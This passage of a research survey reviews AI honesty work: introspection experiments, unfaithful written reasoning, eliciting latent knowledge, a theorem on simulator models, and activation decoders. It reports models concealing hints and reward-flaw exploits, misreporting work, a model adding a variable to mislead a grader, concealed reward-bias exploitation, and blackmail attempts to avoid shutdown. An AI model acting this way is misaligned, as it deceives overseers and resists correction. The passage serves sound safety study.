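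Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed their experiment with such objections in mind. They inserted a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and scored only the first token of the answer. On average, three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an insertion. These figures are for concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, so they overstate the models' general ability. Accuracy was below chance for random vectors of the same size, so the models were not locating the concepts by the size of the insertion.

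Zou and colleagues found one small group of attention heads that affects whether the model reports a change and another that affects which position it names. When they reset the first group to the state it has when nothing is inserted, the model tended to answer "none", even while the second group still carried the location. The reporting mechanism is therefore separable, but it could still be a detector of unusual activations. The disagreement over whether that counts as introspection is partly about the definition. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change does count, provided that the report depends on the change and doesn't merely translate it into words.

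For honesty, it may matter more whether a report and the behaviour it describes have a common cause. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose products for fictional characters according to hidden preferences, such as how much a buyer of washing machines cares about noise. The models saw only the choices. In a separate conversation, they then had to state the weight of each attribute. After 1,000 training steps, the choices of one 32-billion-parameter model already followed the preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights hardly matched the ones behind its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlation for its stated weights was 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

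Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately, compared with 0.08 in 32 that chose equally well but reported inaccurately. In the inaccurate models, the components most important for choosing were about eleven layers later than those most important for reporting, perhaps too late for the reports to use. The arithmetic case may have a similar explanation, though nobody has tested that. A shared cause is good evidence that a report is grounded in the process it describes. But the model could also be recalling a fact about the character's tastes, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the second-order representation that Singh and colleagues want, and no other experiment has yet done so.

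### Written reasoning as a self-report

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is only sometimes an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, though readers tend to treat it as one. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal features for the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it.

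Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often models leave out such influences. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark by the user or an answer in the file's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

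The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. Both sets of figures describe models from early 2025, and the rate depends on training. For example, penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to leave things out.

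### When lack of access is an excuse

A model that omits a hint from its explanation still had access to it, because the hint was in its prompt. But the model may have been unable to detect that the hint changed its answer. To do so, it would need to work out what it would have answered without the hint, or represent the hint's effect on its own computation. A statement such as "I chose C because of the chemistry" could therefore be an honest mistake about the cause. Reasoning that mentions the hint and then presents the answer as independent of it would be harder to attribute to an honest mistake.

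The same distinction applies to agents. Muse Glimmer didn't need introspection to know that it had stopped the cluster of servers, because the command was in its transcript. If its report hid this, lack of access to its activations can't be the explanation, although inattention or habit might be. If the user had asked why it stopped the cluster, a wrong answer would have been closer to the arithmetic case. In this respect, it is easier to hold an agent responsible for misreporting what it did than for misreporting why it did it.

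Denials about internal states are harder to judge, because the information is in the activations and not in the text. One can check whether the same model reports the state under other conditions. The Qwen model denied insertions until it was told that introspection was possible, and then it detected many of them, so its earlier denials can't all have come from a lack of information. They don't look strategic either, since the model gained nothing by them. A habit of denial learned in training would explain them.

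A model that was hiding something could give the same denials. By Mahran's theorem, behavioural tests can't detect a model that perfectly hides an ability to introspect. Researchers uncovered an ability that Gemma's ordinary answers mostly didn't show, but only by changing the model itself to remove its refusal direction.

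## Can rewarding correct answers guarantee an honest model?

Developers could try to train a model to be honest by rewarding correct answers, but they can do this only when they can tell which answers are correct, and they most need honest reports when they can't tell. When they can, the reward favours honesty. If a model thinks a program has a 0.7 probability of working, answering "it works" earns the reward with probability 0.7 and answering "it doesn't" with probability 0.3, so its best policy is to say what it thinks.

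### A diamond and a camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) pose the problem with a story about an AI that operates a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. The AI's core is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

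In some of these sequences, a fake replaces the diamond or someone tampers with the camera. The predicted footage looks perfect, so people may approve a plan that loses the diamond. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues want to ask whether the diamond is still in the room and get an honest answer. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, "latent" meaning hidden from the people who ask. More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find plans that get around those too.

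To get answers, they add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal computation. They train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a much stronger AI takes over.

### Translating and simulating

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on those that point to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

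A *direct translator* reads the predictor's variables and converts them into human ones. It finds the points the diamond occupies and checks whether they are inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be a person. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

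In the training cases, people can tell what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people mislabelled some cases, the simulator would score higher because it would reproduce their mistakes. It has learned to answer "What would the evaluator say?" instead of the intended question, and it can do this without planning to deceive anyone.

The simulator may also be easier to learn. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a forum post, argues that a powerful model can already work out which explanation people will find most convincing, while giving a true explanation needs an extra mechanism to translate the model's internal information into human terms. Training that favours short solutions could therefore favour the simulator. True explanations can also look worse to graders. In the post's example, a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream because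 he refuses it every third day, but a grader may prefer the explanation that the day is cold.

### Harder training cases

Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a situation where that method would produce a simulator. They reject the method if the breaker finds one plausible situation, even an unlikely one, because they want a method that works however the network reasons internally.

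One proposal is to find training cases that a reporter gets wrong if it imitates a human viewer. Someone could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage with what she knows happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and she exploits number 9. A viewer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 concludes that nothing happened, so a reporter that imitates this viewer loses points. But a reporter that imitates a person who checks all 100 would get every training case right and still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

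AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. But the predictor learned what it knows through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, and explaining that knowledge in a way people can follow may take far more computation than learning it did. If computation is limited, some of the knowledge would remain unexplained, and a reporter that imitated the best-informed people would miss attacks that depend on it.

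A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the changes to the human Bayes net that would most improve its predictions, and have people reason with the resulting net. But the best net for prediction might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could then use it to predict the footage, but not to label anything else.

### Penalties for simulating

If both reporters answer every training question correctly, developers could still penalise some feature of how the simulator works, such as its complexity. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, so it may be more complex than a translator, but a translator's complexity depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones.

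Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. In their example, the predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. This part of the translator grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects, while the rules people use to reason about the objects grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the simulator is simpler than the translator, so a penalty on complexity favours the simulator.

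Another idea is to penalise answers that form suspicious patterns across many cases. Suppose that harmless-looking actions give a 49% chance of successful tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. The camera then shows a diamond about half the time. The predictor represents these odds, but people don't understand the trick and consider tampering and a safe diamond equally likely explanations for the image. A simulator will therefore report tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in 25%. It will report both together in only 0.5% of cases, whereas independent events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6%. A translator would report 49% and 1%, with no such link between them. Someone who reviewed many answers might notice the simulator's odd pattern, but a simulator could also learn to pass whatever checks people apply, perhaps with less computation than translating.

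According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a contest in early 2022 drew 197 further proposals. The organisers awarded 32 prizes for ideas that overcame all the counterexamples published by then, and described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals. The table lists some ideas from the original paper and the contest.

| Proposal | Why it might favour a translator | How it can fail |
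|---|---|---|
| Penalise long computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Working out what people will believe may be quick |
| Penalise reliance on late stages of the prediction | The predictor computes the theft before the footage | What people will believe may be settled before the theft is |
| Penalise abrupt changes in answers | A simulator's answer flips when tampering becomes just too fast to see | Similar activations may stand for very different situations |
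| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers carry information about the predictor's state | The reporter can hide a code in its wording or in its answers to uncheckable questions |

In the second row, for instance, a robber might make the camera show a safe diamond forever, then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. At the moment of tampering, people are certain to end up believing the diamond is safe, but it may or may not disappear. A reporter that is rewarded more for relying on early stages therefore gets the most reward by reporting what people will believe.

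The third row comes from a story in which a thief puts a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A simulator changes its answer between the ninth and tenth attempts, although hardly anything has changed in the room. But if the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, a small change to its activations, such as inserting "not", greatly changes what they describe, so a translator's answers would also jump.

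These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

### A formal definition of honesty

Friedl and colleagues restate the problem with causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets with two further kinds of variable, one for an agent's decisions and one for its reward. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes when it decides. For an agent that judges code, the diagram could contain these variables:

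- *X*, the code that the agent sees
- *Y*, whether the code is correct
- *D*, the agent's answer
- *E*, the evaluator's verdict
- *U*, the reward, which is 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise

The truth, *Y*, can affect the reward only through the evaluator's verdict, because developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe.

There are two versions of the diagram. The objective model describes how the world actually works, and the agent's subjective model describes how the agent takes it to work. Let P stand for probabilities in the objective model and Pₐ for those in the agent's. When the agent observes *x*, the answer *y* is honest if

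Pₐ(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≥ Pₐ(*Y* = *y*′ | *x*) for every other possible answer *y*′

An agent that thinks the code is 51% likely to be correct is therefore honest if it answers "correct" and dishonest if it answers "incorrect". The definition covers only plain assertions, so the honest answer is the same for an agent that is 99% sure. Judging whether an agent reports its confidence honestly would need a different definition.

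Economists have long known how to reward people for revealing what they think. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the auctioneer hands over the object. A deployed model usually gets no reward for an individual answer, so training has to produce a model that stays honest without being rewarded for it.

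### When honest answers are true

The first theorem gives conditions under which honest and truthful answers coincide. One condition is that the agent observes enough to settle the question. For every observation *x* that can occur, there must be a single value *t* with

P(*Y* = *t* | *x*) = 1

This excludes the referee whose reliable linesmen make an occasional mistake, since nothing he sees reveals it.

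The other condition is that the agent is capable enough. Friedl and colleagues measure capability by regret, written δ, which is the expected reward that an agent gives up compared with the best possible policy. The agent has to keep its regret low under many changes to its environment, such as a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's authors, implies that such an agent must have a nearly correct model of its environment. From this it follows that, for some constant *C*,

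Pₐ(*Y* = *t* | *x*) ≥ 1 − *C*δ

When *C*δ is below 1/2, the agent gives the true value a probability above 1/2. The true value is then the agent's best guess, so the honest answer is true. If *C* were 10, for example, any regret δ below 0.05 would be enough.

The theorem is about which answers are honest, and an agent may give others, even though training on correct answers would seem to reward honesty. A capable simulator also has the true value as its best guess, so it is dishonest by this definition when it gives the evaluator's wrong answer. A less capable agent that gave the same answer might have made a sincere mistake.

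### A thousand code snippets

Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 code snippets, each labelled with an engineer's verdict on whether it works. The model is capable enough to judge every snippet correctly. An honest model gives its own best guess about whether the code works, while an evaluation simulator gives the verdict it expects from the engineer.

| The engineer's 1,000 verdicts | Honest model's score | Simulator's score |
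|---|---|---|
| all correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 wrong, in a pattern the agent can learn | 980 | 1,000 |
| 20 wrong, at random | 980 | 980 |

In the second row, the engineer might approve every snippet that fails only on 29 February. An agent can learn to predict this, and it earns 20 more points by calling the faulty snippets correct. Friedl and colleagues define a learnable mistake as a case in which, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

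most probable *E* given *x* ≠ most probable *Y* given *x*

They prove that if the evaluator makes such mistakes during training, every agent that gets the highest possible expected reward in training is dishonest. More training makes this worse, because a more capable agent is better at learning the engineer's blind spots.

Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer clicks the wrong button on 2% of snippets, the most probable verdict on any snippet is still the true one. A network might memorise the 20 wrong labels, but that wouldn't help it predict verdicts on new snippets.

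The impossibility theorem concerns the first row, where the engineer is always right. Both models score 1,000, and a million more snippets of the same kind would leave them tied. Suppose the developers then deploy the agent on another 1,000 snippets, and attackers have written 50 of them to contain faults the engineer would miss. The honest model is right about all 1,000, while the simulator is right about 950 and approves the 50 dangerous ones.

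The theorem's premises are that the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, that the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but would make some under other conditions, and that the training method does not distinguish between agents that get the highest possible reward in training. The method may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares a goal that gives a point for the answer most likely to be true with one that gives a point for matching the evaluator. Under the training conditions, exactly the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent that pursues the second performs perfectly. Outside those conditions, the goals conflict and the agent follows the evaluator.

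### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that rewarding correct answers can't guarantee an honest model, but not how likely training is to produce one. It would still be true if 999 of every 1,000 training runs produced an honest model. A failure rate of one in a thousand is very different from one in two for developers deciding whether to rely on a model, and they can't work out the rate from the theorem.

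The result also depends heavily on the premise of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Once we assume that training could return any top-scoring agent, we only have to prove that the simulator is one of them. In the abstract, they state the result more broadly, for any training that depends only on an agent's behaviour. But a method that uses only answers may still have a built-in tendency towards one kind of solution. Gradient descent might nearly always find the translator because of how networks learn. The developers would then have honest models, but no guarantee until they understood that tendency.

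The two theorems about capable agents also require that the agent's answer affect its reward only directly, not by first changing something else in the environment. This is true of an agent that labels snippets, but not of one that edits files and is rewarded based on tests later run on those files. The impossibility theorem holds without this restriction.

### When the concepts don't match

All these results assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer.

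Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI that knows flu comes from viruses, and people who think it comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party and the people ask whether there was miasma, Christiano and colleagues lean towards "yes". Although miasma does not exist, something real made the guests ill together, and these people have been calling it miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, they lean towards "no". They set such borderline questions aside and concentrate on plain ones, such as whether the diamond is in the room, because every method they know of fails even on the plain ones.

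Translation into human terms can also lose information. In an example from *Introduction to inaccessible information*, Alice is coughing because of tiny machines that people have no concept of. A model that has to answer in terms people understand might say only that she is sick, which is true but leaves out what they would most want to know. According to the post, Christiano thinks such losses may be tolerable if people can still learn about the consequences they care about, such as whether Alice will recover.

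A model may also have the right concept and fail to connect it with the question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that trains a model without human labels, by searching for answers that fit together well. The researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. The model could surely tell which poem mentioned the sun, but nothing in the question indicated that "better" meant mentioning the sun. Labels would have solved that problem, but they would also have brought back the labeller's mistakes.

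### Ways around the result

Better evaluators would help, though they can't guarantee honesty. If an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every top-scoring agent is dishonest, whereas if it makes no mistakes in training, a top-scoring agent may be honest or dishonest. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, using an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the reporter. In the code example, discarding the 20 snippets with wrong verdicts would leave both models with 980 out of 980.

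Better evaluators also reduce the harm a simulator can do. If the engineer's tools improved until only 5 of the 1,000 later snippets could fool her, a model that simulated her with those tools would approve 5 faulty snippets instead of 50. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends this idea by training a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will learn to answer as an ideal evaluator would want.

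Developers can also plant faults, so that they know the right answer when the engineer doesn't. If they plant 20 faults that she would miss, a model that simulates her scores 980 and an honest one scores 1,000. But this makes the developers the evaluators, and a model can simulate them too. The theorem still applies if there is any fault that they wouldn't recognise.

The theorem assumes that training favours neither the honest model nor the simulator. A preference for simple or fast solutions would break that assumption, but it could favour either one. Which one is simpler depends on how the network represents the world and how much it already represents about people. A developer who adds a complexity penalty without knowing which is simpler may make the simulator more likely.

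Examining internal states is a more direct way to distinguish two models that give the same answers. Developers could compare a model's answers with the information in its activations, or include that comparison in the reward. The experiments with quirky models are encouraging because probes could often read the right answer from the activations when the model gave a wrong one.

As with other probes for truth, it is hard to tell the model's beliefs from its other representations. *Two challenges for ELK* raises the same problem for reporters. The vault's predictor might represent both that the diamond is in the room and that people will think it is, and a probe trained on cases that people can check could learn either one.

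Researchers would need further evidence to choose between two readings of the activations, such as the effects of changing each state. Christiano and colleagues expect that in hard cases this choice will involve much the same consistency checks and preferences for simplicity as training a reporter. Networks with the same behaviour can differ internally, so researchers would also have to repeat the work for each model.

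For developers who had to use a powerful model before anyone solved these problems, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters in different ways and treating a plan as unsafe if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later is most likely a simulator, which typically errs by missing tampering that people would miss. Developers should therefore trust a single alarm over a majority of reporters that report no tampering. The method needs only one reporter to detect each problem, and developers don't have to know in advance which one will. But they can't train the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree with one another, because an alarm would then no longer be evidence of tampering.

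## Can tools outside the model translate its internal states into words?

To compare a model's answers with its activations, developers need to know what the activations contain. A probe detects only a property that someone chose in advance. If a coding agent were hiding something nobody had thought of, nobody would have built a probe for it. Researchers have therefore trained activation decoders, which are language models that take another model's activations as input and write sentences about them.

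### Asking a second model

In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, an early method for training a decoder to answer questions about a model's activations. The training requires activations whose content researchers already know, so they gave a model instructions, for example to talk like a pirate, and saved its activations during the conversation. They then trained the decoder to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations.

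Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added more varied training. Their decoders also answered yes-or-no questions about texts and predicted the words just before or after the point where an activation came from. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation *v* to the oracle's own vector *h* at that position, scaled to the same length:

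*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets, including the one that Cywiński and colleagues trained to hint at a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. With a model that followed coded instructions and never revealed them, the figures were 59% and 52%. But a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

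A decoder can also give a right answer that didn't come from the target. Suppose the target reads "United States" and someone asks the decoder for the currency. If the activations reveal what the text was about, the decoder can answer "dollar" from its own stored knowledge, whether or not the target stores that fact. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six kinds of factual question. A decoder built from Llama 3 averaged 64% with the activations, and the ordinary Llama 3 also averaged 64% with only the original text. For a second model, Ministral, the text alone worked better (68% against 61%). When the decoder stored facts that the target didn't, it often made up answers from its own knowledge.

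This matters for honesty because if someone asks a decoder whether a coding agent knew that the tests had failed, the decoder might recover the log from the activations and infer the failure itself. The secret-word test is less open to this objection because the word isn't in the text.

Activation oracles also invent details and give vague answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced both problems, mainly by training the oracles on questions about what a model would write next when this was hard to predict from its text so far. Their oracles still often invented details. One simple safeguard is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. For the secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept answers for only 19.4% of the items, but 94.3% of those answers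 were right.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

LatentQA can train a decoder only on activations whose contents researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by testing each description against the activation itself. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed form, which here is a few short paragraphs of English.

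The system, developed at Anthropic, consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Both first practise on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. The main training then repeats four steps:

1. The target reads a text, and the researchers take an activation *h* from a middle or late layer.
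2. The verbalizer receives *h* in place of one token in its prompt and writes several alternative descriptions.
3. The reconstructor reads each description, without seeing *h* or the original text, and computes an estimate *ĥ*.
4. The verbalizer earns more reward for descriptions with a smaller squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and the reconstructor's weights change to reduce that distance.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

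1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. The practice summaries alone brought the fraction to about 0.3–0.4, and full training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

A good score is evidence that the descriptions contain information about the activations, because the reconstructor sees only the text. If the descriptions were unrelated to the activations, it could do no better than guess the mean. The information might still be in a hidden code instead of the ordinary meaning of the words. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so they found little sign of a code.

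### How a false description can score well

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a text can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. If a verbalizer wrote "the tests passed" whenever the activation encoded a failure, and "the tests failed" whenever it encoded a pass, the reconstructor would learn to reverse the two and could rebuild every activation perfectly from false sentences. A complete swap is unlikely because both models start from sensible summaries, but the reconstruction reward would not correct one.

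Smaller errors of this kind occur. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The name still indicates the right subject, so it may help the reconstructor. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction worsened most when the claim was true, less when it was false but related to the topic, and least when it was false and unrelated. These differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

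The autoencoders produced false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details, and a claim that appeared at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. These findings all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check, and nobody knows how often the autoencoders' claims about the model's internal states are false.

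A description can also omit something important with little effect on its score. Even a score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and Lampinen and colleagues studied features that controlled a network's answers while accounting for much less variance than that.

Later work has tried to reduce the false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reward a description for how well it predicts the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of a single best estimate. In three families of models, this limited the growth of false claims during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims and let the decoder use several layers and positions at once. They tested whether the decoder could reveal that a hint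 had misled a model, or that a model had silently made something up. Performance improved on all their tests early in training but later got worse on some, so training a decoder longer for reconstruction doesn't always make it better at finding what an auditor needs.

### What the models registered and didn't say

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model had to solve a sum with a calculator the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded the model had noticed the discrepancy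 but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

Another case looks more like strategic misreporting. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions of its internal states referred to the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The model's written output did not mention this.

The autoencoders' descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any token's description indicated this suspicion. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. These rates depend heavily on the rule that one token in 50 is enough to flag a response.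 If one description in a thousand wrongly indicated suspicion, and these errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of responses.

In a fuller test, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. The model's developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study listing biases in the models that score AI answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit those biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known biases.

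Agents with the new autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hadn't reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the new autoencoder didn't help agents find many more of the individual quirks, and it didn't help agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training. An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed some of the biases, but not that the model knew they were its scorers' biases. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the model being investigated, so its weights contained some knowledge of the invented study. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it might have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activations.

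### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool at Anthropic that needs no trained decoder. The Jacobian lens measures which words a model would become more likely to say, now or later, if an activation grew slightly stronger in its current direction. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here record how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes a little. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

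*J* = average of ∂(final vector at the same or a later token) / ∂(vector at the chosen layer)

They multiply an activation by *J*, rescale the result, and apply the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Averaging over many texts picks out words that the activation tends to make the model say in general, regardless of what it is about to say in this text.

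In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readout showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively later layers. In another experiment, the model thought of a sport without saying which, and "Soccer" appeared in the readout. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model said it had thought of rugby.

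A trained decoder can add its own knowledge or make up a plausible story. The lens has no second model that could do this, and it takes little compute, since it needs one matrix multiplication per layer. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. But the lens gives only a list of separate tokens. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and a concept with no single-token name may not appear clearly.

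The directions that the lens reads account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but they seem to matter far more for what the model can report. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another along these directions, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the concept's representation. They caution that a well-practised behaviour might not use these directions, so a habitual false report might not show up in the readout.

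Researchers outside Anthropic have also used the lens. The pilot study in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* used it on one model before the model replied, and the readout depended on what the customer was owed. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, reports in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that his team replicated several of the experiments on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much smaller and older model.

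### Checking a decoder when nobody knows the answer

Researchers can test a tool by planting a fact in a model and checking whether the tool finds it. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model with the same hidden aim as the altered Haiku, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the aim. But a planted fact may be unusually easy to find. Nanda suspects that this kind of training can make a model represent the planted subject all the time, which might not happen in a model with a secret that wasn't planted.

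Agreement between tools also provides evidence. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with an autoencoder on signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. A simple score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" separated positions the autoencoder had flagged from others with an AUROC of 0.85. Nanda considers this some support for both tools, but notes that both rely on how the model represents words, so they could make the same mistakes.

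The two tools can be more informative when they disagree. An early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned drinking vodka. The autoencoder's output indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker from the start of the message, but the lens showed nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka". When researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, which supports the autoencoder's output.

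A more direct test is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" and changed it to fit "mouse". The reconstructor turned both descriptions into activations, and the researchers steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time. In another experiment, the model had to give an odd number, but its prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no numbers, so it did more than push the model towards a particular word. However, the model's behaviour in this experiment depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the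 publicly available version.

Success with one edited phrase in these tests doesn't confirm the rest of the description, and an intervention can also have side effects. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a test in which it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. When they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", the model wrote that this was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. They conclude that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda objects that the removal may have changed its behaviour partly by stopping it from writing those words, which would itself affect what it did next.

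Finally, a description can lead to a prediction that people can check in other evidence. In the Russian case, the descriptions led researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English whose answers had stayed in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is strong support for the descriptions, because the check doesn't depend on trusting the decoder. But a successful prediction shows that a tool adds information only if the model's visible text wouldn't have led to the same prediction. One commenter on Nanda's review tested the lens on a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 as a detector, and a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the commenter had required in advance to count the test as a success.

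### Evidence from inside and evidence from behaviour

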